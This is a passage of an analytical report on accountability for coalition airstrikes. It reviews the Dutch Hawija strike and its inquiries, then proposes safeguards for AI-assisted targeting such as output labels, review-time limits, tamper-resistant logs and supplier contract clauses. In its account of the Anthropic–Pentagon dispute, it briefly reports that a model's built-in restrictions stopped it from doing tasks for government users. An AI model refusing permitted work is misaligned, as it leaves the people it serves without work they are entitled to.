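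No Dutch lawyer or intelligence officer worked alongside the red card holders in Qatar, although the Americans had advised their partners to send such experts. The Dutch detachment's legal adviser was at its air base in Jordan. The red card holders used the information they had to get the attack moved from 21:00 to around midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. The commission considered this careful. The delay was a sensible precaution against the bombs, but it couldn't protect people asleep nearby from a much larger explosion.

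The pilots were the last people who could have called off the attack. Two weeks earlier, ministers had told parliament that a pilot looks at the target's surroundings and assesses the risk to civilians once more. A pilot making that check could abort if a bus pulled up outside the warehouses, but the main danger at Hawija was indoors, where a pilot could not see it.

On the five-question test, the red card holders had the authority to refuse a strike but lacked the knowledge to judge it. The next step is to ask who posted them there without intelligence support. In October 2014 the Dutch military intelligence service warned the chief of defence that Dutch officers at coalition headquarters could not see the data behind American targets. The following month it estimated that a stronger intelligence position would take dozens of extra posts, several million euros, and nine months to a year.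 The cabinet had already limited the air detachment to 250 people, and the service said that moving its existing staff would weaken other missions. The first Dutch intelligence officers joined the targeting work in Qatar in May 2016.

Those who set and kept the staffing level come closer to passing the test than the red card holders, because they had authority, a written warning and months to think. Even for them, the trace is incomplete because the defence ministry never gave the commission the chief of defence's reply.

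Better staffing might not have saved anyone. The cabinet notes that the commission did not conclude it would have changed the outcome, and the American agencies had missed the explosives despite full access to the intelligence. Still, an intelligence officer could have asked how much explosive was in the warehouses, and the fact that nobody knew might have been a reason to refuse the strike.

### What ministers told parliament

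Parliament could have asked these questions too, but ministers gave it a more reassuring picture than their own staff had:

| Date in 2015 | What ministers told parliament | What Dutch staff already knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | All partners gave the highest priority to minimising harm to civilians, through a careful targeting process | Dutch staff in Qatar had had to take an American harm calculation on trust |
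| 18 May | The pilot reassesses the risk to civilians before an attack | Dutch officers could not see the intelligence behind American targets |
| 23 June | As far as was known, Dutch air strikes in Iraq had caused no civilian casualties | The detachment commander had reported possible deaths at Hawija, and an American inquiry had found them credible |

The answer of 23 June depended on what counts as "known". The coalition had no troops in Hawija, so nobody had counted bodies, but senior officials had good reason to believe that civilians had died. The commission found that ministers had misinformed parliament. In 2025 the cabinet accepted that ministers should have told parliament as soon as the suspicion arose.

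The Dutch government also conceded that its predecessors had suggested that contributing aircraft would give the Netherlands access to classified information. In its defence, it said that the government had depended on its allies for information both before and after the strike. That explains some of the delay in 2015, but not why the public learned of Dutch involvement only in October 2019, from journalists at NOS and NRC.

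### Waiting for another nation's inquiry

The American military carried out two investigations. The first, in the days after the attack, found it credible that civilians had died. The second was a "15-6", the type of administrative inquiry that Central Command later opened into Minab. The investigators finished it on 25 September 2015. They considered civilian casualties plausible and concluded that the military leadership had met all its obligations under the law of war. The Netherlands received a copy of the investigation only on 22 January 2016, after pressing for it.

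Dutch prosecutors therefore had little information. A Dutch commander has to send them a report after every use of weapons, and the report on Hawija mentioned destroyed industrial buildings but no suspected casualties. The defence ministry didn't tell the prosecutors about possible civilian deaths until eight months after the strike. By then it was long past the right time to preserve records and interview the staff in Qatar.

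The Sorgdrager Commission started work more than five years after the strike and obtained two versions of the 15-6 report with different levels of classification. Its difficulties were not limited to American files:

| Record | Owner | What the commission obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that identified the factory | United States | A mention of four reports, with their sources blacked out |
| Observations of civilian life around the site | United States | No detailed data |
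| Harm estimate | United States | Few documents, supplemented by interviews |
| Video of the attack and its aftermath | Netherlands | An edited version in 2021 and the originals in 2025 |
| Intelligence service's correspondence with the chief of defence | Netherlands | A refusal at first, then an incomplete set in 2025 |

An ally's secrecy can't explain the last two rows. The Netherlands could, on the first day, have given its own inquiry everything it held, and the remaining gaps would have shown exactly what to request from Washington.

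### The video that still existed

The F-16s that attacked Hawija stayed overhead to assess the damage, but smoke and heat hampered them, according to a declassified memo by Ministerie van Defensie (2016), the Dutch defence ministry. An American-led operations centre then took over the assessment with a drone. The Dutch found it hard to get information from that centre, so they had another F-16 film the area the next morning, which was a good way to obtain independent evidence.

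In November 2022 the ministry told the commission that staff had judged this footage irrelevant and recorded over it the next day. The commission published its report in January 2025 without it. On 24 March the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported on the missing video, and three days later the defence minister announced that staff had found it at Leeuwarden air base. The commission watched the video, saw that the explosion had destroyed the industrial zone and part of the neighbouring residential district, and reopened its inquiry.

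By then the commission had destroyed its approved interview records, as its protocol required four weeks after publication, so it had to rely on an internal thematic summary to compare the witnesses' statements with the footage. A protocol that protects witnesses can also prevent anyone from checking their evidence later, so an inquiry might do better to seal its interview records for some years.

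The addendum of January 2026 concluded that officials and service members had obstructed the search for the truth. A separate inquiry under Harm Brouwer, which reported the following month, found no sign that anybody had withheld the footage on purpose, according to a letter from the minister to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). Brouwer blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving. Both findings can be true, because officials can obstruct an inquiry without meaning to.

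The inquiries contradict each other on some facts. The Sorgdrager Commission thinks that footage from the morning flight, or parts of it, reached The Hague almost immediately, because the deputy chief of defence remembered seeing it there. Brouwer found that the ministry had at most about seven seconds of it before 8 June, in a compilation where nobody recognised it. They also disagree about why Dutch staff made that compilation, which the minister saw on 9 June. The Sorgdrager Commission says the Americans requested it for publicity about a successful attack, while Brouwer says it was for the American damage assessment.

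Brouwer considered the footage of limited operational value because the drone's pictures were sharper. But he acknowledged that the Dutch had their own pictures several days earlier, which matters for establishing what officials knew and when.

### Was the commander's report truthful?

The Sorgdrager Commission criticised the Dutch detachment commander for leaving the suspected deaths out of his report to the prosecutors. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) reports that he ticked "no" because he had seen no hard evidence. The minister asked three outside experts to examine his conduct, and they cleared him in December 2025. They had read all of the more than 500 such reports from the first Dutch deployment, and only one mentioned suspected civilian casualties. Commanders consistently reported only what they or a partner had observed.

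The commission relied on the written rule, which required commanders to report suspicions, while the experts gave weight to the usual practice of reporting only confirmed facts. As in the Black Hawk case, practice had gradually diverged from the rule. The usual practice is a fair defence of the commander, particularly as he had telephoned the ministry within hours to warn of possible civilian deaths. But it does little to justify the reporting system, because prosecutors who receive only confirmed facts will rarely learn of suspicions they ought to investigate.

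The commander's telephone call also changes who is accountable, because people in The Hague then knew of the suspicion and could have told the prosecutors themselves.

### Apologies, money and the court case

The cabinet apologised in March 2025, and on 15 January 2026 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, repeated the apology in Hawija, where he met about 100 residents. The government still says that the attack was lawful because ISIS's bomb factory was a military target and the operation complied with the law of war. That law allows an attack that kills civilians if the attacker has taken feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

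Survivors and relatives have sued the Dutch state in The Hague, and the state's main defence is that the attack was lawful. Annabel Nanninga, an MP who supports the government's position, explained the reasoning in a 2026 debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*. She argued that if the attack was a lawful act of war, the Netherlands must acknowledge the consequences but is not liable for them. The case was still pending at the time.

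The Sorgdrager Commission left the question of lawfulness to the judges. They may find it hard to answer, because whether the precautions were adequate depends on an estimate and intelligence that belong to the United States. State immunity prevents the claimants from suing the United States in a Dutch court instead.

The Dutch government has funded aid instead of compensating individuals. It spent about €4.4 million on two reconstruction projects and has promised another €10 million for the community. It says that after ten years it is almost impossible to establish who lost what, and that payments might reach former ISIS sympathisers. In the debate, several MPs rejected the claim that losses are too hard to establish. They cited journalists who had found that an Iraqi compensation office and a local charity, Ashor, had files on the victims, and said that the defence ministry had contacted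 neither. They also pointed out that the Netherlands had made voluntary payments in Afghanistan without admitting liability.

Community projects do little for survivors who have moved away. The ministry might be right that many claims are impossible to verify, but it can't know how many without reading the files. Even the number of dead is disputed. The commission's figure is at least 70, while *Committee Sorgdrager*, a statement by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did research in Hawija, gives at least 85.

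### What the Netherlands changed

The most important reform concerns who has to say yes. A red card holder could only stop an attack, so the attack went ahead if he had no objection. Under the new arrangement, a national approval authority has to give permission for every Dutch strike, and works with a team that includes at least a lawyer and an intelligence specialist. The cabinet has also promised to:

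- place the team, where possible, at the headquarters that receives the relevant information and takes the decisions;
- support it from home with targeting experts and the military intelligence service;
- tell parliament before a mission how far Dutch forces will depend on an ally's intelligence, and what risks follow;
- seek a letter of intent with regular partners on matters to settle before an operation, including reports of civilian casualties;
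- inform prosecutors of every internal inquiry into the use of force.

These measures give Dutch officers more expertise but no right to see an ally's evidence. The team's location depends on the partner's consent, and the cabinet accepts that some reliance on the Five Eyes is unavoidable. The team's main power is to refuse when an ally won't answer. It is hard to predict whether the team would use that power against a close ally in the middle of a campaign.

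A later inquiry revealed a weakness that the Hawija reforms had not specifically covered. In March 2026 the ministry acknowledged that a Dutch strike on a University of Mosul building ten years earlier had killed seven civilians. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the Americans had last updated the intelligence seven weeks before the attack. When the building was hit, the ISIS members seem to have already left, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing nearby. The Netherlands had had an additional legal adviser in Qatar since July 2015, but its intelligence officers had not yet started work there at the time.

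Seven weeks was within the coalition's limit, which remains classified. The investigators therefore recommended that future missions assess the time between the last intelligence update and the attack, and consider the risks of relying on a partner's intelligence. Even a loose age limit would have caught the Minab school's entry, but the Mosul case shows that a limit can be too long for a city where people move from week to week. The right limit depends on how quickly a building's use might change, so a single number can't suit a whole campaign.

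The Mosul inquiry also found that information did not reliably reach the nation that had dropped the bomb. Airwars reported possible civilian deaths to the American military in 2017, but Central Command judged the report "non-credible" for lack of information and did not pass it on. The Netherlands learned of it from the press in 2023. Dutch investigators then visited the site and interviewed survivors, but Central Command has not changed its assessment. The inquiry recommended agreements requiring partners to tell the Netherlands immediately about any reported casualties from Dutch weapons.

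### If the analyst were an ally's AI system

If the Americans had used an AI system to pick out the factory, rate the expected harm and send the result to Qatar, much of what went wrong would probably have gone wrong anyway. If the system's data didn't include the quantity of explosives, its estimate would have been no better founded than the commander's. The Dutch officers would still have received a conclusion without the evidence, because the secrecy rules that cover intelligence reports would also cover a model's inputs. They would also still have had no lawyer or intelligence officer with them.

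Reconstructing the decision could be harder if an AI system had supported it. The CIA put its concern about nearby housing into words, and years later the commission could find them in an exhibit to the American inquiry. If a system had converted that concern into a slightly higher score, the commission might have found no statement of it. An inquiry that began five years later, as the Dutch one did, might also find that the company had replaced the model several times and kept no working copy of the original.

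AI could also increase the pace of strikes. Dutch F-16s used weapons in urban areas about 24 times a month before May 2015 and about 67 times a month in the period that followed. At 67 strikes a month, an approval team working 12 hours a day would have more than five hours for each. If AI helped the coalition produce ten times as many strikes, the team would have about half an hour for each.

Software could improve some of the records. It can show the date of the last intelligence update beside each target and block approval once that update is more than a set number of weeks old. It can also count the minutes of observation, keep both versions of a harm estimate with the reason for the change, and log who opened a target file before a meeting like the one on 28 May. The Netherlands would need its own copy of these records and would have to negotiate for it before the operation, perhaps in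 the letter of intent.

Someone would also have to hand over the records. Defence staff had made the Hawija footage searchable by 27 September 2024, four months before the Sorgdrager Commission published its report, but nobody told the commission.

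## Assigning accountability and keeping it assigned

Accountability for the clinic strike had several gaps, and closing one would leave the others open. Making an officer responsible for the model's threshold wouldn't give three reviewers more time for each target, and a perfect log is of little use to a parliament that has no right to read it. The remedy depends on which question of the accountability test somebody failed.

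### A decision nobody owns

Nobody in the clinic case was responsible for the model's threshold or for rechecking old records. A headquarters could give such a decision to one officer or to a committee. A committee brings together people who each know part of the problem, and it keeps working when one of them leaves. But each member can later say that the others agreed. A single officer can't do that, but may know less and may be on leave when something goes wrong.

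The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, an early version of the rules for Australia's civilian agencies, lets an agency give the role to an individual, the chair of a body, or several officials. One department, whose statement appears on an ANU Cybernetics page, has a committee that oversees AI and a chief information officer who is the accountable official. The title can mean little, however, because the standard does not make these officials responsible for the agency's uses of AI. Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that the government exempted defence and intelligence agencies, so the standard never applied to the armed forces.

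Australia's armed forces have a stricter rule. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), drawn up in 2025, require an identifiable official to answer for what an AI-enabled function does or decides, and for the results. This Accountable Officer changes as the system moves from purchase into service, and the department must document each transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must record the system's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. Officers who delegate the work remain accountable for it, and everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

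This rule would probably have required somebody to sign for the clinic model's default threshold. But it covers only Australian defence officials, so it can't assign an owner to a partner's data. Even the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, follows a separate ethics framework.

An officer who is named as accountable for an AI system but has no power over it is a scapegoat. The Australian policy requires Accountable Officers to monitor, address and report certain risks, but does not expressly give them the power to switch a system off. A coalition should give its officers that power, and the right to refuse the job in writing until someone fixes a stated problem. A written refusal would bring the problem to a superior who can fix it.

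Britain assigns responsibility one level higher. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires each major organisation in the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). All of them have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The RAISO makes sure that each project has suitable roles and assurance, and a RAISO who takes over a system must understand and accept the risk. Every year, each organisation's board sends a statement of ethical assurance to one of the ministry's most senior officials. Projects must also analyse how they divide work between people and AI to ensure that there is "no accountability gap". The ministry concedes that the directive is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools are unfinished.

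JSP 936 uses "must" for duties and "should" for good practice. The RAISO must be satisfied that another country's AI system meets British policy before Britain uses it, but when Britain shares its own system, the RAISO should first be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner's use would meet that policy. If Britain were the lender, in nation C's position, it would therefore have a weaker obligation to ask about the threshold than if it were the borrower.

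It is probably best for one officer to set the threshold, with a committee that advises and records its disagreements. There may be some decisions, such as admitting a new partner's data, that no government will leave to a foreign officer. A committee can make these decisions if it records each nation's vote and its chair has to explain the result.

### Which commitments bind

The newest American rule mainly concerns suppliers. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This limits what a supplier may forbid but doesn't settle who is accountable when a lawful use goes wrong. Under principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, its personnel remain responsible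 for the AI they develop and use. It is unclear how much influence those principles still have, since Hegseth's memorandum discusses responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for clear human responsibility so that someone is accountable. They are a political commitment, and a member that ignores them faces no penalty.

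The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for armed forces to use AI within a responsible human chain of command and for senior officials to oversee high-consequence applications. It says defence personnel should be able to audit a system's data sources and documentation. States should also define each system's uses, test it for those uses, train its users, and be able to deactivate it if it behaves unexpectedly. But the declaration is voluntary and creates no forum that could question anyone.

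| Commitment | Whom it binds | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States and individuals in a conflict | A duty to verify targets, with no named owner for an AI system |
| Australian policy | The defence department and armed forces | A named officer and documented transfers |
| JSP 936 | British defence staff, where it uses "must" | A senior officer in each organisation |
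| Hegseth's memorandum | American officials, and suppliers through contracts | Fewer limits from suppliers |
| NATO principles | Nobody in law | A shared standard |
| Political Declaration | Nobody in law | A list of safeguards |

A state can give a voluntary promise more force by putting it into its own rules, and the Australian department describes its policy as implementing the declaration. Three summits on responsible military AI have also produced only voluntary documents. At the latest, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the result, but the United States and China did not. Of the main binding agreements on AI, the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. Coalition members therefore have to put their obligations to each other in writing themselves.

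### Labels for missing knowledge

An approver who lacks knowledge can be given the underlying evidence, new imagery of the target, or a label that describes the evidence. Access to the evidence is best, but partners often refuse it. New imagery takes time and aircraft. A label takes little effort to provide, and the approver can use it to recognize when the evidence or new imagery is necessary.

JSP 936 requires staff to mark documents and images that they produced with AI. For high-risk products, it only recommends that the person who owns the risk can find out how developers built and tested the AI. A nomination marked "AI-assisted" would therefore comply with the binding part without revealing that the clinic's record was six years old. A more useful label might look like this:

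| Field | Entry for the clinic | What an officer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Record A-4471, nation A | Find out whether two reports share an origin |
| Age | Describes the site six years ago; last reviewed in March | Ask for new imagery despite the recent review |
| Model | Version 3.2, tested in desert towns | Ask whether the test suits this city |
| Uncertainty | Right 6 times in 10 at this score; second answer "clinic" | Decide how much more checking the target needs |

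The uncertainty field should contain a tested success rate because scores from different models aren't comparable. Nation B's officers may be used to a system in which 0.71 is a strong score. The version number also lets staff withdraw bad outputs. If version 3.2 turns out to confuse clinic aerials with military ones, they can search for every target it ranked, including those that nation B has already copied.

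A label is useful only if it stays intact when an item moves between national systems. If the receiving system has no field for some of the label's information, it should attach the original label or reject the item.

Secrecy is a fair objection to exact dates, because the time of an image might reveal when a satellite passed overhead. An age range such as "more than two years" would protect the source and still warn the approver. But Nation A could correctly date a record that had been wrong from the start, so a building close to homes or hospitals still needs a new check.

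### Limits for missing time

At 12 minutes a check, the three reviewers can handle only 15 of the 40 nominations that arrive each hour. The best answer is to hire five more reviewers, if trained people are available. Shortening the check makes sense only if timed trials show that reviewers still catch the same errors. If neither option works, the headquarters needs to limit the number of approvals.

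A limit on approvals creates a queue. With 25 nominations left over every hour, 200 would be waiting after eight hours, and the reviewers would need more than 13 hours to clear them. By then the enemy might have left some of the buildings and families might have moved in. Nominations should therefore expire unless someone updates the intelligence. Raising the model's threshold would also shorten the queue, but the headquarters would miss some real command posts.

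Commanders will object that the enemy won't wait. Exempting forces under attack would cover the most urgent cases. In other cases, a named commander could lift the limit for a fixed period, in writing and with a reason. This might not save the clinic, but an inquiry would then be able to identify who chose to give the reviewers less time, rather than finding only the reviewers who had too little.

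The limit should apply to each reviewer over a short period, because a daily total would allow 100 approvals in quick succession. It also needs to remain a maximum. If superiors start treating 15 an hour as a target, reviewers may hurry through difficult cases to reach it.

### Records that survive and people who must answer

A tamper-resistant log makes later changes visible. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Changing one word in entry 212 changes its hash and every hash after it. Suppose the headquarters sends its latest hash to all three capitals at midnight. If someone rewrites entry 212 a week later and recalculates the hashes, the one for that midnight won't match the copies in the capitals.

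The capitals can compare hashes without seeing one another's entries, which meets part of the objection about secrecy. The method can't detect a change made before midnight, or an entry that was false when it was written. The log also has to identify people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical authorisation but not who bears legal responsibility for it. Each software account in the log therefore needs a human post listed beside it.

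Partners should also agree on how long to keep records. The Dutch inquiry into Hawija began more than five years after the strike, so ten years is a reasonable minimum. Partners should stop all deletion as soon as they receive a credible report of civilian harm, before anyone decides whether it is true.

The records should include a working copy of the model. On 5 March 2026, five days after the Minab strike, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. The public doesn't know whether Anthropic's model Claude played any part in the strike, and the removal didn't necessarily destroy evidence. But a sealed copy of the model and the saved inputs would let investigators repeat the analysis after the software is withdrawn.

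After a strike, each nation can investigate alone, or the coalition can hold a joint inquiry. A national inquiry can start quickly and order that nation's personnel to testify. It works well when one country supplied the data, the model and the aircraft. In the clinic case, a joint inquiry is better because a national one would have access to only part of the evidence. The joint inquiry should include an investigator from each country who can open that country's files. If nation A won't release a document, an investigator with the right clearance could read it and answer written questions, such as whether anyone had warned that the record was old.

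Governments that fear losing control over their own personnel can limit the joint inquiry to establishing facts and leave discipline and prosecution to each nation. The agreement should also let every government pass the findings to a security-cleared committee of its own parliament. Otherwise one nation could take part in the inquiry and then use its rights over the documents to keep another nation's parliament from reading the findings.

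### What a supplier owes and what it controls

A legal review does not bind a supplier directly, but the purchasing contract can make the review's conditions binding. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and Australian officials must seek early advice on whether AI in a weapon system needs such a review. It is debatable whether a model that only ranks buildings needs one, but a state can review it anyway. The state can then limit its approval to certain uses and make it conditional on the supplier providing particular test results.

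JSP 936 shows what a contract can demand. British teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence and to justify their confidence in any third-party software they include. The directive also requires a record of the origin of all training and test data. An inquiry would most need continuing access to data and algorithms, but the directive only recommends that contracts consider it.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows where a supplier's control ends. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. He accused it of seeking "veto power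 over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions in the contract. The department's version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores. An inquiry into a strike would therefore have to get the prompts and scores from the department.

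Anthropic had more influence before delivery, when it trained the model and decided what to sell. The federal appeals court in Washington said that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The district court described one such case, in which a health agency was using the commercial version, and found that the company had worked promptly to resolve it. A supplier can shape in advance what a model will refuse to do, or which buildings it tends to misjudge, and still be unable to intervene during a strike.

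The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September the appeals court, applying a different statute, upheld the supply chain label by two votes to one and left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

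Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, declared that its leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. If a contract did require such a call, whoever answered it would have authority over an operation, so the authority map should include that person and they should be accountable for how they used that authority.

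Vague limits also cause trouble. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* reports that OpenAI's replacement contract contains negotiated restrictions that leave room for interpretation. Such a contract should name the official who interprets its restrictions, so nobody has to argue about their meaning during an operation.

Hegseth's approach simplifies accountability in one respect, since a commander who may use a model for any lawful purpose can't blame the supplier's rules. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. Officers need that knowledge whoever sets the rules. A contract can deny the supplier a veto and still require it to report known weaknesses to the officer accountable for the system.

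### Five clauses for sharing AI outputs

The following clauses are a starting point for negotiation. The numbers suit the clinic headquarters and would need changing elsewhere.

1. *Ownership.* "Each shared AI system has one accountable officer, whom the parties name in an annex. This officer may suspend the system's outputs at any time. A successor takes over only after signing a statement of the system's known limits." The parties should reopen this clause after a change of command, or when a reorganisation abolishes the officer's post.

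2. *Labels.* "A party that shares an AI output attaches its source number, the age of the information, the model version, the tested success rate and the second-best answer. A party that copies the output keeps the label attached." A new model version, data source or receiving system should reopen it.

3. *Time.* "No reviewer accepts more than five nominations an hour. Only the coalition commander may raise this limit, in writing, for up to 24 hours." A change in the threshold should reopen it, as should timed trials in which a proper check takes longer than 12 minutes.

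4. *Records.* "Each party keeps its logs, inputs and a working copy of every model version for ten years, and sends the latest hash of its log to the other parties daily. After a credible report of civilian harm, no party deletes anything relevant." A change of supplier, an order to remove software or a member's departure should reopen it.

5. *Answers.* "Within 72 hours of such a report, every party that supplied data, a model or forces joins a common inquiry and names an officer to answer its questions. A party that withholds a document names the official who decided to do so." The first refusal should reopen this clause, and so should a new member with different secrecy laws.

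Under these clauses, each government keeps its right to refuse to take part in a strike. The company is not a party to them, so nation C would have to put matching duties into its contract with the company, especially on preserving old versions and answering an inquiry. Defence ministries often record such arrangements in a memorandum that no court can enforce. A treaty would be stronger, but the operation might be over before parliaments approved it.

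A reopened clause should stay in force while the parties discuss it. If the model has changed, analysts could use its outputs as leads, but nobody should nominate a target based on them until the new version has passed its tests and the staff have learned its weaknesses. Learning the weaknesses may take longer than the tests. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

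A new version of a model like Claude is easy to recognise because the developer has to train a complete replacement. Changes to settings or data feeds are harder to judge, and if every small adjustment reopened the agreement, officers would soon start approving them without reading them. The headquarters could instead keep a fixed set of 500 buildings whose use it has verified and run the system on them after each adjustment. If more than five buildings crossed the threshold, the accountable officer would have to call the parties together.
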